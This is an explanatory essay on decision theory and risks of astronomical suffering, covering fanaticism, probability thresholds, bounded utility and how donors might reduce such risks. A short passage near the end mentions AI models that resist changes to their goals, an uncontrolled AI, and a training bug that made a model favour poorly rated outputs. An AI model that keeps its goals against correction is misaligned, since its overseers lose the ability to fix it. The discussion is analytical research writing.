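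Kosonen's main objection to tail discounting is that a trader could exploit anyone who uses it, because the rule violates independence. Independence is the principle that if a person prefers one option to another, they should still prefer it when a lottery decides whether they get either.

That could go wrong for a donor who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. Suppose grant A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a million units of suffering, and grant B is certain to prevent 100. The donor prefers A, which is worth roughly 1,000 units. But the donor does not have the money yet, only a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of paying for grant A. The ticket's chance of preventing any suffering is 1 in 100,000, so the donor ignores it. A ticket with the same odds of paying for grant B is worth about 1 unit, so the donor pays a small fee to swap the grant A ticket for that one.

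If the ticket then wins, the donor prefers A again and pays a second fee to switch back. They have now paid two fees to end up with what they had at the start. If the ticket loses, the donor has paid one fee for nothing. In either case, the donor would have done better to keep the original ticket.

A donor could avoid this by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Kosonen thinks that combining resolute choice with ignoring small probabilities leads to untenable results.

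Few donors will meet a trader like this, but the change of mind could do harm even without one. A scenario that depends on space settlement might fall below the threshold today and rise above it once settlement has begun. People who followed the rule would do nothing while prevention was cheap and start work when it might be too late.

### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Smith keeps the idea that people may ignore some risks but gives up the probability threshold, because he thinks no such threshold can handle the following case. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, although they might kill someone on the way. Hardly anyone would get the painkillers by entering an innocent stranger in a lottery in which one marked ticket means death. But with enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill anyone than the drive.

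Smith argues that a death on the road would need a special explanation, such as the brakes failing, the driver fainting, or someone running into the road. The marked ticket coming up would not need one, because some ticket had to come up. He calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it would need explaining, given the evidence a person has. Under his theory, people may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough and weigh the rest by probability as usual.

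Smith gives outcomes degrees of abnormality, starting from 0 for the most normal. The degrees follow two rules that matter for a list of scenarios:

abnormality of "A or B" = the lower of the abnormalities of A and B

abnormality of "A and B" = abnormality of A + further abnormality of B, given A

The first rule holds because explaining how "A or B" came about only requires explaining one of them. A set of outcomes is therefore as abnormal as its least abnormal member. This solves the asbestos problem, because if finding asbestos in the wall is normal enough to matter, at least one of the two colours must be normal enough to matter on its own.

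Under Smith's theory, risks that a person may ignore individually also don't add up to one that counts, however many there are. If each of 1,000 s-risk scenarios has an abnormality of 5 or more, and a person may ignore anything above 4, the possibility that at least one of them will happen also has an abnormality of at least 5, so the person may ignore that too. On this theory, the aggregation argument fails unless at least one scenario on the list is normal enough to count by itself.

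Smith recognises that this can lead to trouble. He describes an earthquake-damaged building whose roof will fall if any one of its 20 supports fails. Engineers have tested each support, and a failure would be improbable and abnormal. If each has a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the roof has about an 18% chance of falling. But a collapse is no more abnormal than the failure of one support, so the theory might let someone move in without considering that risk.

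He leaves this problem open, but replies that a probability threshold does no better, since anyone can divide the collapse into many improbable outcomes. That is true of a threshold for single outcomes, but tail discounting would count an 18% chance of collapse however finely someone divided it. The roof example also closely resembles the aggregation argument, since both involve many unlikely failures, any one of which is enough for disaster. Most people would want to know the total risk before they moved in, so the defender of s-risk work has the better case here.

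Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections to Smith's theory in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* The theory can rank the two playground paints as equal. It might allow people to ignore diseases that are abnormal but cheap to treat. It might also allow them to ignore some of the most severe risks, such as very high levels of radon in building materials, because extreme levels are more abnormal than ordinary ones.

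Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers the first objection by using ordinary expected value to break ties. This works better for Smith's theory than for the gambler in Kosonen's example, because the theory ignores the same states of the world for every option.

His other answers depend on the evidence a person has. Smith thinks someone with no symptoms who has never noticed a tick bite may ignore the risk of Lyme disease when booking a holiday, because having it would be abnormal. If they find a bite, the disease needs much less explanation and they may have to consider it. Likewise, a high radon level would be abnormal if inspectors had tested the building materials and found them safe, but not if we knew only that most such materials release little radon.

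He partly agrees with his critics about severe risks, but he doesn't regard this as a fault in his theory. In Balfour's example of the two grocery shops, he thinks the shopper may ignore the risk of colliding with the envoy, however terrible the resulting war would be. His theory doesn't require this, since people may always choose to maximise ordinary expected value. It could therefore excuse a donor who ignored s-risks, but it would not show that a donor who worked on them had made a mistake.

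Abnormality is also only one way to think about risk. *Three conceptions of risk* quotes an earlier admission by Smith and two co-authors that their account cannot provide everything people need from the idea of risk. Smith himself still uses probability to weigh the outcomes that remain after he excludes the abnormal ones.

### Whether s-risks are abnormal

Whether someone who accepts Smith's theory may ignore s-risks depends on the most normal scenario on the list. An unprecedented event may need little explanation once its causes are in place, so the fact that no s-risk has ever happened does not justify ignoring them. It is a fact about frequency, like the average level of radon.

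People already farm animals cruelly because it is profitable, so if they settled other planets, cruel farming there would need no special explanation. Settlement itself may need some. If, for illustration, settlement has an abnormality of 1 and cruel farming adds 0, the scenario has an abnormality of 1 + 0 = 1. A dictator who ruled several planets and tortured their inhabitants would need more explanation. If his rise to power adds 2 to the 1 for settlement, and his taste for torture adds 1, that scenario has an abnormality of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

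A person who may ignore anything with an abnormality above 2 could then ignore the dictator but not the farms. The list as a whole has an abnormality of 1, the same as the farms alone. In this theory, one scenario with a good precedent supports the case for prioritising these risks more than any number of strange ones.

The figures could change with the evidence. If cultured meat became cheaper than meat from animals, a civilisation that still kept billions of animals in cages would need a special explanation. The abnormality of settlement is also open to dispute. Either people will settle other planets or they won't, and Smith's rules give at least one of these possibilities an abnormality of 0. If neither needs more explanation than the other, both have 0. Cruel farming on other planets would then have 0 too, and no threshold would let anyone ignore it as abnormal.

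## Whether tiny chances of enormous harm should count in full

Even a long list of s-risks can have a tiny total probability, such as 1 in a million. People who don't ignore risks below some probability threshold have to decide how much weight to give them. If they use expected value, they count these risks in full, so a 1 in a trillion chance of an s-risk matters as much as a certain loss a trillionth as bad. Many people think this gives tiny probabilities too much weight.

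### Fanaticism about gains and losses

Fanaticism is the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a certainty if the stakes are high enough. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defines it separately for gains and losses. A fanatic about gains would give up a very good outcome for a gamble that will almost certainly end badly but has a tiny chance of something good enough. A fanatic about losses would accept a very bad outcome for certain to avoid a gamble that will almost certainly end well but has a tiny chance of something bad enough.

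Fanaticism about gains can sound absurd. Fanatics would give up a guarantee of hundreds of millions of years of justice and prosperity for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of some even better future, although all life on Earth would die at once if the gamble failed. Tarsney notes that many people find fanaticism about losses less counterintuitive. S-risk work requires only that kind, because it involves giving up a certain benefit to avoid a small chance of vast harm.

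Anti-fanatics about losses hold that some probabilities of disaster are so small, and some guaranteed losses so large, that people should risk the disaster, however terrible, rather than accept the loss.

Fanaticism about losses does not imply that any particular s-risk is bad enough to matter. A fanatic could think that a 1 in a trillion chance of torture on a million planets is not worth enduring a headache to prevent, and that only a chance of something far worse would be. With expected value, we can calculate exactly how bad the disaster must be. Maximising expected value implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

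Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, starts with a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria or to fund research on computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research donation has a minute chance of enabling such computers to run infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If that is typical, many people would dismiss s-risks even if their total probability were 1%, which is not tiny.

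Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*, 2024) replies that his objection to fanaticism gets stronger the more he thinks about it, so it is not just a first impression.

### From certainty to 1 in 100,000

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of giving 100 years, and so on. Each offer looks better than the last. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of any extra life, and dies that night.

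The same argument works for suffering. A 99% chance of ten years of agony seems worse than one year for certain, and a 98% chance of 100 years seems worse still. Suppose that each step lowers the probability by 1% of its previous value and makes the suffering ten times as long:

| Steps | Probability | Years of agony |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 98.01% | 100 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 10¹⁰⁰ |
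| 1,146 | about 1 in 100,000 | 10¹¹⁴⁶ |

The number of steps comes from solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.00001:

n = log 0.00001 ÷ log 0.99 ≈ 1,145.5

If every step makes things worse, a 1 in 100,000 chance of the final outcome is worse than the certain year of agony, so people should accept that year to avoid that chance. Another 1,604 steps would lower the probability to 1 in a trillion.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Reckless theories imply the conclusion, so recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. On timid theories, at least one step is false. On non-transitive theories, every step holds, so each risk is worse than the one before, but the last risk is still not worse than the first.

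Suppose someone who is timid about losses refuses to go beyond step 500, where the probability is about 0.66%. They would rather face any amount of agony at a very slightly lower probability than 10⁵⁰⁰ years of it at 0.66%. Beckstead and Thomas think their objections to timidity are, if anything, stronger for losses than for gains.

The tenfold increases make each step easy to accept, but no real disaster could keep growing that fast. If the suffering starts at one unit and can't exceed one unit for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe, it reaches its limit after 80 steps, when the probability is still 45%. Growth of only 2% per step would stay within that limit, multiplying the suffering by about seven billion over 1,146 steps. But 2% more suffering at a 1% lower probability is close to an even trade, so people could refuse it without seeming timid. The argument therefore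 supports fanaticism as a general principle better than it supports giving full weight to s-risks that could actually happen.

Barrett thinks the argument exploits vagueness. Like Peterson, he favours a vague threshold, so no single 1% cut seems to make a probability negligible, although some probabilities clearly are. He accepts that a large enough increase in the stakes can make up for a slight fall in probability, but only if both probabilities are above the threshold. Because the threshold is vague, nobody can find the step where the argument fails. A donor also can't use Barrett's defence to decide whether 1 in a million is negligible, because he deliberately leaves the threshold open.

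### Each individual's chances

Tarsney finds another argument for fanaticism more compelling, though it doesn't convince him. Its main premise is that two options are equally good if they give every possible individual the same chance of each kind of life.

Suppose 100 million possible people are divided into 100,000 groups of 1,000, and a lottery has 100,000 tickets. Under one plan, each ticket is assigned to a different group, and the group whose ticket wins is brought into existence to live in torment, so there are exactly 1,000 victims whichever ticket wins. Under another, all 100 million people are brought into existence in torment if one particular ticket wins, and nobody is if any other ticket wins. Every possible person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a life of torment under both plans, so the plans are equally bad. A 1 in 100,000 chance of 100 million tormented lives is therefore as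 bad as 1,000 such lives for certain.

The argument also assumes that adding enough miserable lives can make any outcome worse than any other. Suppose that 1,000 tormented lives would make a good future worse than a mediocre one. The argument then implies that people should choose a certain mediocre future over a good one with a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100 million tormented lives. With a trillion tickets and a trillion groups, it implies that they should also choose the mediocre future over a good one with a 1 in a trillion chance of a quadrillion tormented lives.

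The version for gains assumes instead that adding enough happy lives can make any outcome better than any other. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of torture has to reject this, because they think a world with such torture remains worse than one without it, however many happy people are added. But they can still believe that adding enough tortured people would make any world worse than any other, so they can be fanatical about preventing s-risks without having to pursue tiny chances of paradise. People who think that worlds with different numbers of inhabitants can't be compared would reject both assumptions.

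Tarsney himself objects to the premise about individuals' chances. If gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, he can construct two that give every possible individual the same chances, even though every outcome of one is better than every outcome of the other. The premise implies that the two gambles are equally good, which is hard to believe.

Tarsney also gives an example without infinities. A black hole will destroy the Earth in 50 years, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two starships. One will work only if the universe is vast and has many other civilisations, and the other only if it is much smaller and probably has none. Scientists think the two possibilities are equally likely, and the choice makes no difference to any individual's chances. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer the ship that works in the smaller universe, because some civilisation will then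 probably survive either way.

If he is right, people may care about how the whole world turns out as well as about each individual's chances. They can then deny that the two lottery plans are equally bad, but they still have to decide which is worse. Someone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophes would choose the plan that might torment 100 million people as the worse one, and so would give s-risks even more weight than the argument does.

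### A limit on how much suffering can count

The usual way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how much any outcome can count in a decision. Expected utility theory allows this, because it replaces the amount of suffering with its disutility, which need not grow in proportion. For example, someone might use this formula:

disutility = suffering ÷ (suffering + 1,000,000)

If the world contains no other suffering, 1,000 units of suffering have a disutility of about 0.001, a million units have 0.5 and a trillion have 0.999999. No amount can reach 1, so a 1 in a million chance of even the worst s-risk has an expected disutility of less than 0.000001, which is less than about a thousandth of the disutility of 1,000 units for certain.

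Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness itself has a limit, because a further year of misery seems as bad as the one before. Defenders of bounded utility can agree and say that the limit reflects an attitude to risk. For losses, though, this attitude is extremely reckless in the everyday sense. Suppose a coin toss brings 10¹⁰ years of misery if it lands heads. Someone whose disutility is already close to its limit at 10¹⁰ years would accept 10⁸⁰ years instead, in return for one more second of pleasure if it lands tails.

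The answer also depends on how much suffering there is elsewhere. If the world already contains ten billion units that nobody can prevent, the formula gives these results:

| | No other suffering | Ten billion units already |
|---|---|---|
| Disutility added by 1,000 more units | 0.001 | 0.00000000001 |
| Disutility added by a trillion more units | almost 1 | 0.0001 |
| Chance at which the trillion matters as much as a certain 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

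Learning that animals on a distant planet had suffered terribly long ago could therefore make people give s-risks about 10,000 times as much weight relative to the certain harm. *Tiny probabilities of great value* argues that it would be strange for uncertainty about a planet 500 light years away to affect our choices when we can't influence what happens there. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces this kind of problem. The table also shows that bounded utility doesn't always prevent tiny probabilities from determining our choices.

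### Games with no worst outcome

Barrett also finds bounded utility unconvincing, but argues that fanaticism has serious problems of its own when there is no limit to how good or bad things can be. One of them involves the St Petersburg game, in which, as in the Pasadena game, the result depends on how many coin tosses it takes to get heads. In a version with suffering, one toss leads to 2 units of suffering, two tosses to 4, three to 8, and so on:

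½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

If every possible result of a game is finite but the expected suffering is infinite, someone who goes by expected value must consider the game worse than any of its results. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics who don't use expected value face similar games.

A trader could exploit this. Suppose a fanatic has to play a slightly harsher version of the game, with one extra unit of suffering in every result. They pay a small price to play the ordinary version instead, with a different coin. The trader then tosses the coin for the harsher game and reveals the result, which is bound to be finite. The fanatic now prefers that result to the ordinary game, which nobody has played yet, and will accept any finite amount of extra suffering to switch back, even though they could have kept the harsher game from the start.

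A trader can also exploit people who ignore small probabilities, as the donor with the grant tickets found. Barrett accepts this but argues that the fanatic's possible loss is worse because it has no limit. So he doesn't think people should become fanatics to protect themselves from traders.

These games matter less for s-risks if the universe limits how much suffering can exist, because nobody could run them. People could then apply expected value to every physically possible s-risk without facing the paradox.

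Barrett prefers to ignore tiny chances of making a large difference. In one example, a donor can save 1,000 lives or fund research with a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. Those lives also have a separate 1% chance of existing anyway. If the donor ignored only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, they would fund the research, because the total chance of such a good future is too high to ignore under any plausible threshold. Under Barrett's rule, only the chance added by the donation counts, and it is small enough to ignore, so the donor saves the 1,000 people. Similarly, if the total probability of s-risks were 1% and a grant would lower it by 1 in 10¹⁸, the rule would allow a donor to ignore the reduction.

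But small changes add up. Suppose a government ignores any change in risk below 1 in 100,000, and passes 2,000 laws that each bring a small benefit and raise the probability of an s-risk by 1 in 200,000. Together, the laws raise the risk by one percentage point, but the government has counted none of it. Barrett describes a similar case with money, in which the threshold is 5%. Someone who is certain to receive a million dollars accepts a 95% chance of it in return for a $50 bonus, and then a 90% chance in return for another $50. The total loss of 10 percentage points is above the threshold, so they then pay to go back to the start.

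### A middle view

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues against always ignoring small changes, because they accumulate. Suppose a lottery with 100,000 tickets will decide how the future goes, and someone will always accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm, however large, in exchange for a certain benefit of one unit. They accept an offer that improves the outcome of every ticket by one unit but worsens the outcome of ticket 1 by 100,001 units. They then accept the same offer for ticket 2, and so on through all the tickets. By the end, every ticket has gained 100,000 units and lost 100,001, so the future is certain to be one unit worse than if they had refused every offer.

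In Tarsney's version, the gains and losses balance exactly. The person considers each offer an improvement but ends up where they started, so their preferences are circular.

Tarsney therefore thinks that rational people can't always be fanatics, because of cases like the St Petersburg game, and can't ignore every tiny change in probability either. Between these limits, they may choose their own attitude to extreme risks, and may have no settled preference between some pairs of options.

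This leaves room for s-risk work. People may weigh suffering in proportion to its amount up to some enormous threshold, and let its weight level off only beyond that. If the threshold is more suffering than the universe could hold, they will weigh every real s-risk by its expected value without being fanatics. Refuting fanaticism therefore doesn't show that a 1 in a million chance of an s-risk should count for little. But on Tarsney's view, people may also let the weight level off much earlier, so defenders of s-risk work can't call someone irrational merely for giving such a chance little weight.

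### What nobody knows about the rest of the world

Tarsney thinks people have less freedom than this in practice, because they are uncertain how much happiness and suffering exists beyond their influence, which he calls background uncertainty. Its effect depends on a principle called stochastic dominance. Applied to suffering, the principle is that one option dominates another if, for every amount of suffering, it is no more likely to lead to at least that much, and for at least one amount it is less likely to. Tarsney thinks every reasonable theory should rank the dominant option higher.

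Suppose someone can accept one unit of suffering for certain or run a 1 in 5 risk of 1,000 units. Neither option dominates the other, because accepting the unit guarantees some suffering, while running the risk will probably lead to none. Now add background suffering that the choice can't affect, in five equally likely cases. This is a version for losses of an example that Barrett discusses:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
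|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background suffering | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total after accepting one unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total after running the risk | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Accepting the unit gives possible totals, in order of size, of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while running the risk gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000. Accepting the unit now dominates running the risk, even for someone who would otherwise have preferred the risk.

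The table is contrived, because the disaster happens only when there is no background suffering. But Tarsney showed in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) that enough background uncertainty can have this effect on many choices that maximise expected value. It does not have this effect when a choice's advantage in expected value depends on a small enough probability of an extreme result.

Tarsney gives a rough rule for where that limit lies when the stakes are astronomical:

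smallest chance that must count ≈ certain benefit ÷ spread of background value

The spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the background value. He estimates that uncertainty about past human lives alone makes it at least billions of lives. If the certain benefit is saving one life and the spread is a billion lives, people must count a chance of 1 in a billion. Including other animals would increase the spread, so people would have to count even smaller chances.

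He thinks donating to reduce the risk of extinction probably passes this test. More extreme precautions may not, such as wearing full protective equipment to work every day in case you carry an unknown germ that could wipe out humanity.

The same rule applies to losses if extremely bad backgrounds are likely enough, value adds up impartially across everyone who ever lives, and people judge options by the total value of the world. Barrett judges options by the difference they make, so he can reject the conclusion, though he admits that this sometimes means choosing an option that another one dominates. If Tarsney is right, uncertainty about the distant past also affects what people should do today, and critics of bounded utility find that sort of dependence strange.

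### At 1%, 1 in a million and 1 in a trillion

The earlier donor again chooses between preventing 1,000 units of certain suffering and eliminating an s-risk, but the s-risk would now cause a trillion units if it occurred. The table shows which harm the donor should prevent under each position. The bounded utility rows use the formula above, and the last row assumes a background spread of a trillion units.

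| Position | Total of 1% | Total of 1 in a million | Total of 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | S-risk | S-risk | Certain harm |
| Bounded utility, no other suffering | S-risk | Certain harm | Certain harm |
| Bounded utility, ten billion units already | S-risk | S-risk | Certain harm |
| Ignoring the worst 1 in 10,000 (Buffon's threshold) | S-risk | Certain harm | Certain harm |
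| Ignoring the worst 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton's threshold) | S-risk | S-risk | Certain harm |
| Permissive view, no background uncertainty | Either | Either | Either |
| Permissive view with background uncertainty | S-risk | S-risk | Certain harm |

When the chance of enormous harm is 1%, the dispute about fanaticism makes little difference. Only the permissive view without background uncertainty lets the donor choose to prevent the certain harm instead, because it allows people to limit the weight they give to suffering as sharply as they like.

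If the s-risk has a 1 in a million chance of happening, removing it prevents a million units of harm in expectation, a thousand times as much as the other grant. A donor who ignores chances below Buffon's threshold or Condorcet's would still choose to prevent the certain harm.

At 1 in a trillion, even expected value favours preventing the certain harm, because removing the s-risk prevents only one unit in expectation. If the s-risk would instead cause a quintillion (10¹⁸) units, removing it prevents a million units in expectation. Expected value and Monton's threshold then favour removing it, while Buffon's threshold and both versions of bounded utility still favour the other grant. Background uncertainty no longer determines the choice, because 1 in a trillion is below the smallest chance that must count, which is 1,000 ÷ 1 trillion, or 1 in a billion. Tarsney's view therefore permits the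 donor to choose either grant.

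## From a high total risk to a reason to act on it first

In the examples so far, the donor could remove an entire s-risk with one grant. Real grants only lower a risk's probability slightly, and the size of that reduction matters as much as the size of the risk. Someone could accept that s-risks have a total probability of 1% and still find no project that lowers it enough to be worth the money.

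### What an act changes

To value an act, take the change it makes to each scenario's probability, multiply it by the suffering that scenario would cause, and add up the results:

value of an act = (fall in probability of scenario 1 × its suffering) + (fall in probability of scenario 2 × its suffering) + …

If the act makes a scenario more likely, that scenario's term is negative.

Take the earlier list of 1,000 scenarios at 1 in 100,000 each, with a million units of suffering at stake in each and 10,000 units expected in all. The table shows what some measures would achieve if the scenarios are independent, and if they all depend on a common cause with a probability of 1 in 10,000:

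| How the scenarios are related | Measure | Fall in total probability | Expected suffering prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Remove one scenario | At most 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Independent | Make every scenario 1% less likely | About 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| One common cause | Remove one scenario | Almost none | 10 |
| One common cause | Make the cause 1% less likely | 1 in a million | 100 |

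A longer list therefore strengthens the case only for acts that affect many of its entries.

A common cause weakens the aggregation argument by lowering the total probability, but it also means that one intervention could reduce many risks at once. Making 1,000 independent scenarios 1% less likely might take 1,000 projects, while one project could be enough if the scenarios shared a cause. Defenders who stress how unrelated s-risks are therefore get a higher total probability, but they also make the risks harder to reduce on their account.

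DiGiovanni recognises this in his case for focusing on the worst outcomes, which assumes that a fairly small set of factors accounts for much of the expected suffering. He compares it with mental illness. If no single root cause explained most mental illnesses, someone who wanted to improve mental health might have to choose among separate treatments for many conditions. His assumption is compatible with Baumann's claim that s-risks have many unrelated causes, as long as "many" means about ten. If the 1,000 scenarios fall into ten equal groups, each with its own cause, removing one cause prevents 1,000 of the 10,000 units.

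The cause also has to be something people are willing to change. Most s-risks seem to depend on space settlement, but some people want a civilisation that spans the galaxy. DiGiovanni imagines one side lobbying governments against space exploration while the other lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted their money and would have done better to compromise.

### Risk factors

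In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann looks for places to intervene. A risk factor makes a disaster more likely or more severe without being a disaster itself. For example, bad government can increase the damage by hampering the response, even though it does not cause a particular disaster. Baumann prefers to study such factors because individual s-risk scenarios tend to be highly speculative.

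Knutsson lists several risk factors that researchers have proposed, including certain advanced technologies, large-scale space settlement, conflict, malevolent people with power, and a lack of effort to prevent s-risks. He adds the ability to create vast numbers of new beings, since a fixed population limits how much severe misery there can be. He also suggests that some philosophical ideas may be risk factors, such as the view that adding happy lives is important even if it means more extreme suffering, though he does not want anyone to suppress these ideas.

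The evidence for these s-risk factors has to come from smaller disasters and from reasoning about how larger ones might happen. Nobody has records of s-risks to study, the way doctors can study the records of many patients to identify the risk factors for heart disease.

The factors probably make each other worse. A war is more dangerous if a sadist is running it, and even more dangerous if he has advanced technology. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* therefore recommends keeping many factors at fairly safe levels instead of trying to eliminate one. If the chance of an s-risk were proportional to the product of four factors, lowering each by 10% would lower the chance by about 34%, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. Eliminating one factor would lower the chance to zero in this model, but nobody knows how to eliminate war or sadism.

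Many of these factors also contribute to other problems, which makes it easier to find allies but also means other people may already be working on them. DiGiovanni gives the example of political polarisation. Reducing it arguably makes s-risks less likely, but many people who have never heard of s-risks already try to reduce it because they want better government. An extra donor may therefore make less difference than you would expect from the small number of s-risk researchers.

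### Broad and targeted measures

A targeted measure tries to block a specific path to an s-risk, while a broad one works on factors that many paths share, including unforeseen ones. DiGiovanni treats the distinction as a matter of degree and isn't sure which kind is better. Targeted measures interfere with fewer things, so they are generally less likely to backfire, but they depend more on a particular theory of how an s-risk would come about.

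One of the targeted measures he favours is research on cooperation between AI systems. Two systems with different but reasonable standards of fairness might fail to agree and harm each other, even if neither aims to cause suffering. Researchers are looking for bargaining methods that both would have an incentive to adopt, and for ways to train an AI's preferences so that it is less likely to enter a harmful conflict.

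He is less confident about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Alignment could prevent an uncontrolled AI from running huge numbers of computations that suffer. But people in control of an obedient AI might still spread wildlife to other planets or mistreat digital minds, and some of those people might be malevolent.

Alignment could also almost succeed, which might be worse than failing completely. Most goals an AI could end up with have nothing to do with suffering, but an AI that has almost learned to reduce suffering has a goal that involves it, and might increase it by mistake. OpenAI once had a minor accident of this kind, when a bug made a language model favour outputs that people rated poorly instead of avoiding them.

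The table uses invented figures to show how alignment work could make success more likely and still increase the risk:

| Outcome | Chance of an s-risk after it | Probability without the work | Probability with the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's goals have nothing to do with suffering | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 40% |
| Near miss | 1 in 10 | 1% | 2% |
| Success | 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 58% |

The overall chance of an s-risk rises from about 0.15% to 0.25%, almost entirely because near misses become twice as likely. If the work left near misses at 1% and raised success to 59%, the chance would fall slightly.

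Broad measures can backfire too. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings might lead a future civilisation to protect animals and digital minds, but it might also lead that civilisation to create more of them because it values their lives, and some of those lives could be miserable. If an AI learned this wider concern in reverse, and tried to harm these beings instead of helping them, it would have more victims than if it had reversed a narrower concern.

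Promoting suffering-focused views might provoke people with other values to promote theirs, and some converts might take drastic action based on a poor calculation. DiGiovanni therefore recommends encouraging the kind of moral reflection that open-minded people with many different views would welcome. He also mentions reforms that make political compromise easier, which would help people who care about powerless beings protect them, even if those people are a minority.

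Reducing one type of s-risk can also increase another. If humans settled other planets, they could relieve the suffering of any animals there, but they could also cause suffering on a far larger scale.

### Knowing which way an act will push

Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) explains why it is hard to know whether any act does good in the long run. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. You both get everywhere a little later than you otherwise would have, and so you delay or hurry other people. A difference of a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so somebody will probably have a different child because of you. Everything that child does is then an effect of your stopping to help, and most of it matters more than whether the old lady got across the road.

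These effects don't die away over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the deed grows with each generation. They are also unlikely to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total's average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, reaching about 800 units after a million effects. The deed therefore has roughly an even chance of making history worse overall.

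Greaves does not think this should stop anyone from helping. This is one of her simple cases, so we can ignore the unforeseeable effects and decide based on the benefit to the old lady.

Her argument doesn't work in complex cases, where there are reasons on both sides, as the *Summary of Cluelessness by Hilary Greaves* explains. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings is such a case. Treating the good and bad effects as equally likely would ignore the reasons for each. The donor doesn't know which terms are positive in the formula for the value of an act.

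DiGiovanni replies that people may be able to influence which lasting state the world enters, meaning a state it would not leave for a very long time, if ever. Examples might include a permanent world government or rule by a powerful AI. An AI will tend to keep its present goals because it judges every plan by them, including any plan to change them.

Suppose the world is heading for one of two lasting states. An s-risk has a 5% chance in the worse state and a 1% chance in the better one. A grant that makes the better state more likely by 1 in 1,000, at the expense of the worse one, lowers the chance of an s-risk by:

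0.001 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000

The donor only needs to know how the grant affects the choice between the two states and how prone each one is to s-risks. They do not have to predict what will happen over the following million years.

Knowing which state is worse may be hard, as DiGiovanni admits. If the donor is only 60% sure, and the gap is the same size either way, the expected reduction falls to 1 in 125,000, and at 50% it is zero. If the donor can't say whether the right figure is 40% or 60%, the grant could be helpful or harmful in expectation, and the reply doesn't solve the problem. Lasting states also help less if the world drifts slowly towards s-risks whichever state it enters.

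He also suggests helping future people prevent s-risks, since they will know more about the dangers, although they will have less time to prepare. We could leave them research on the causes of large-scale suffering and strong norms against risking it. But we would still need to know which kinds of knowledge and power they would use well.

### What one donor can change

Even when the direction is clear, the change may be minute. Kosonen works out what a donor called Shivani could do with $10,000. She could save about 2.5 lives by paying for mosquito nets, or she could give the money to AI safety. Kosonen assumes, conservatively, that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next 100 years, and that a billion dollars would reduce that risk by 1% of its size. Shivani's donation is 1 in 100,000 of a billion dollars, so it lowers the probability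 by:

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000001, or 1 in 10 billion

If she gave the money to pandemic prevention instead, she would lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 50 trillion. The AI donation saves more lives in expectation than the nets if the future would otherwise contain more than 25 billion people, which Kosonen thinks plausible. The least certain figure is the 1% reduction for a billion dollars, because there is no record of how much past spending on AI safety reduced the risk.

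Nobody has a comparable figure for s-risks. If we borrow Kosonen's, $10,000 would reduce a total probability of 1% by one ten-millionth of its size, a reduction of 1 in a billion. With a trillion units of suffering at stake, that prevents 1,000 units in expectation. The donor's other option is to prevent 1,000 units of certain suffering, so expected value now favours neither grant. It clearly favoured the s-risk grant when that grant removed the whole risk. With a million units at stake, the donation prevents a thousandth of a unit in expectation.

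The total probability still matters if money reduces a risk by a fixed proportion. If the total were 1 in a million, the same donation would prevent only a tenth of a unit from a trillion. Raising the total to 1%, as the aggregation argument does, would make the donation 10,000 times as valuable, provided the money works equally well against every scenario.

A donor might decide that a chance of 1 in a billion is too small to bother with. Kosonen responds with an example in which an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it, but together they would probably succeed. If every crew decides that its own chance is too small to justify the small effort of trying, the asteroid will almost certainly hit. Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities need to consider what others are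 doing as well as their own contribution.

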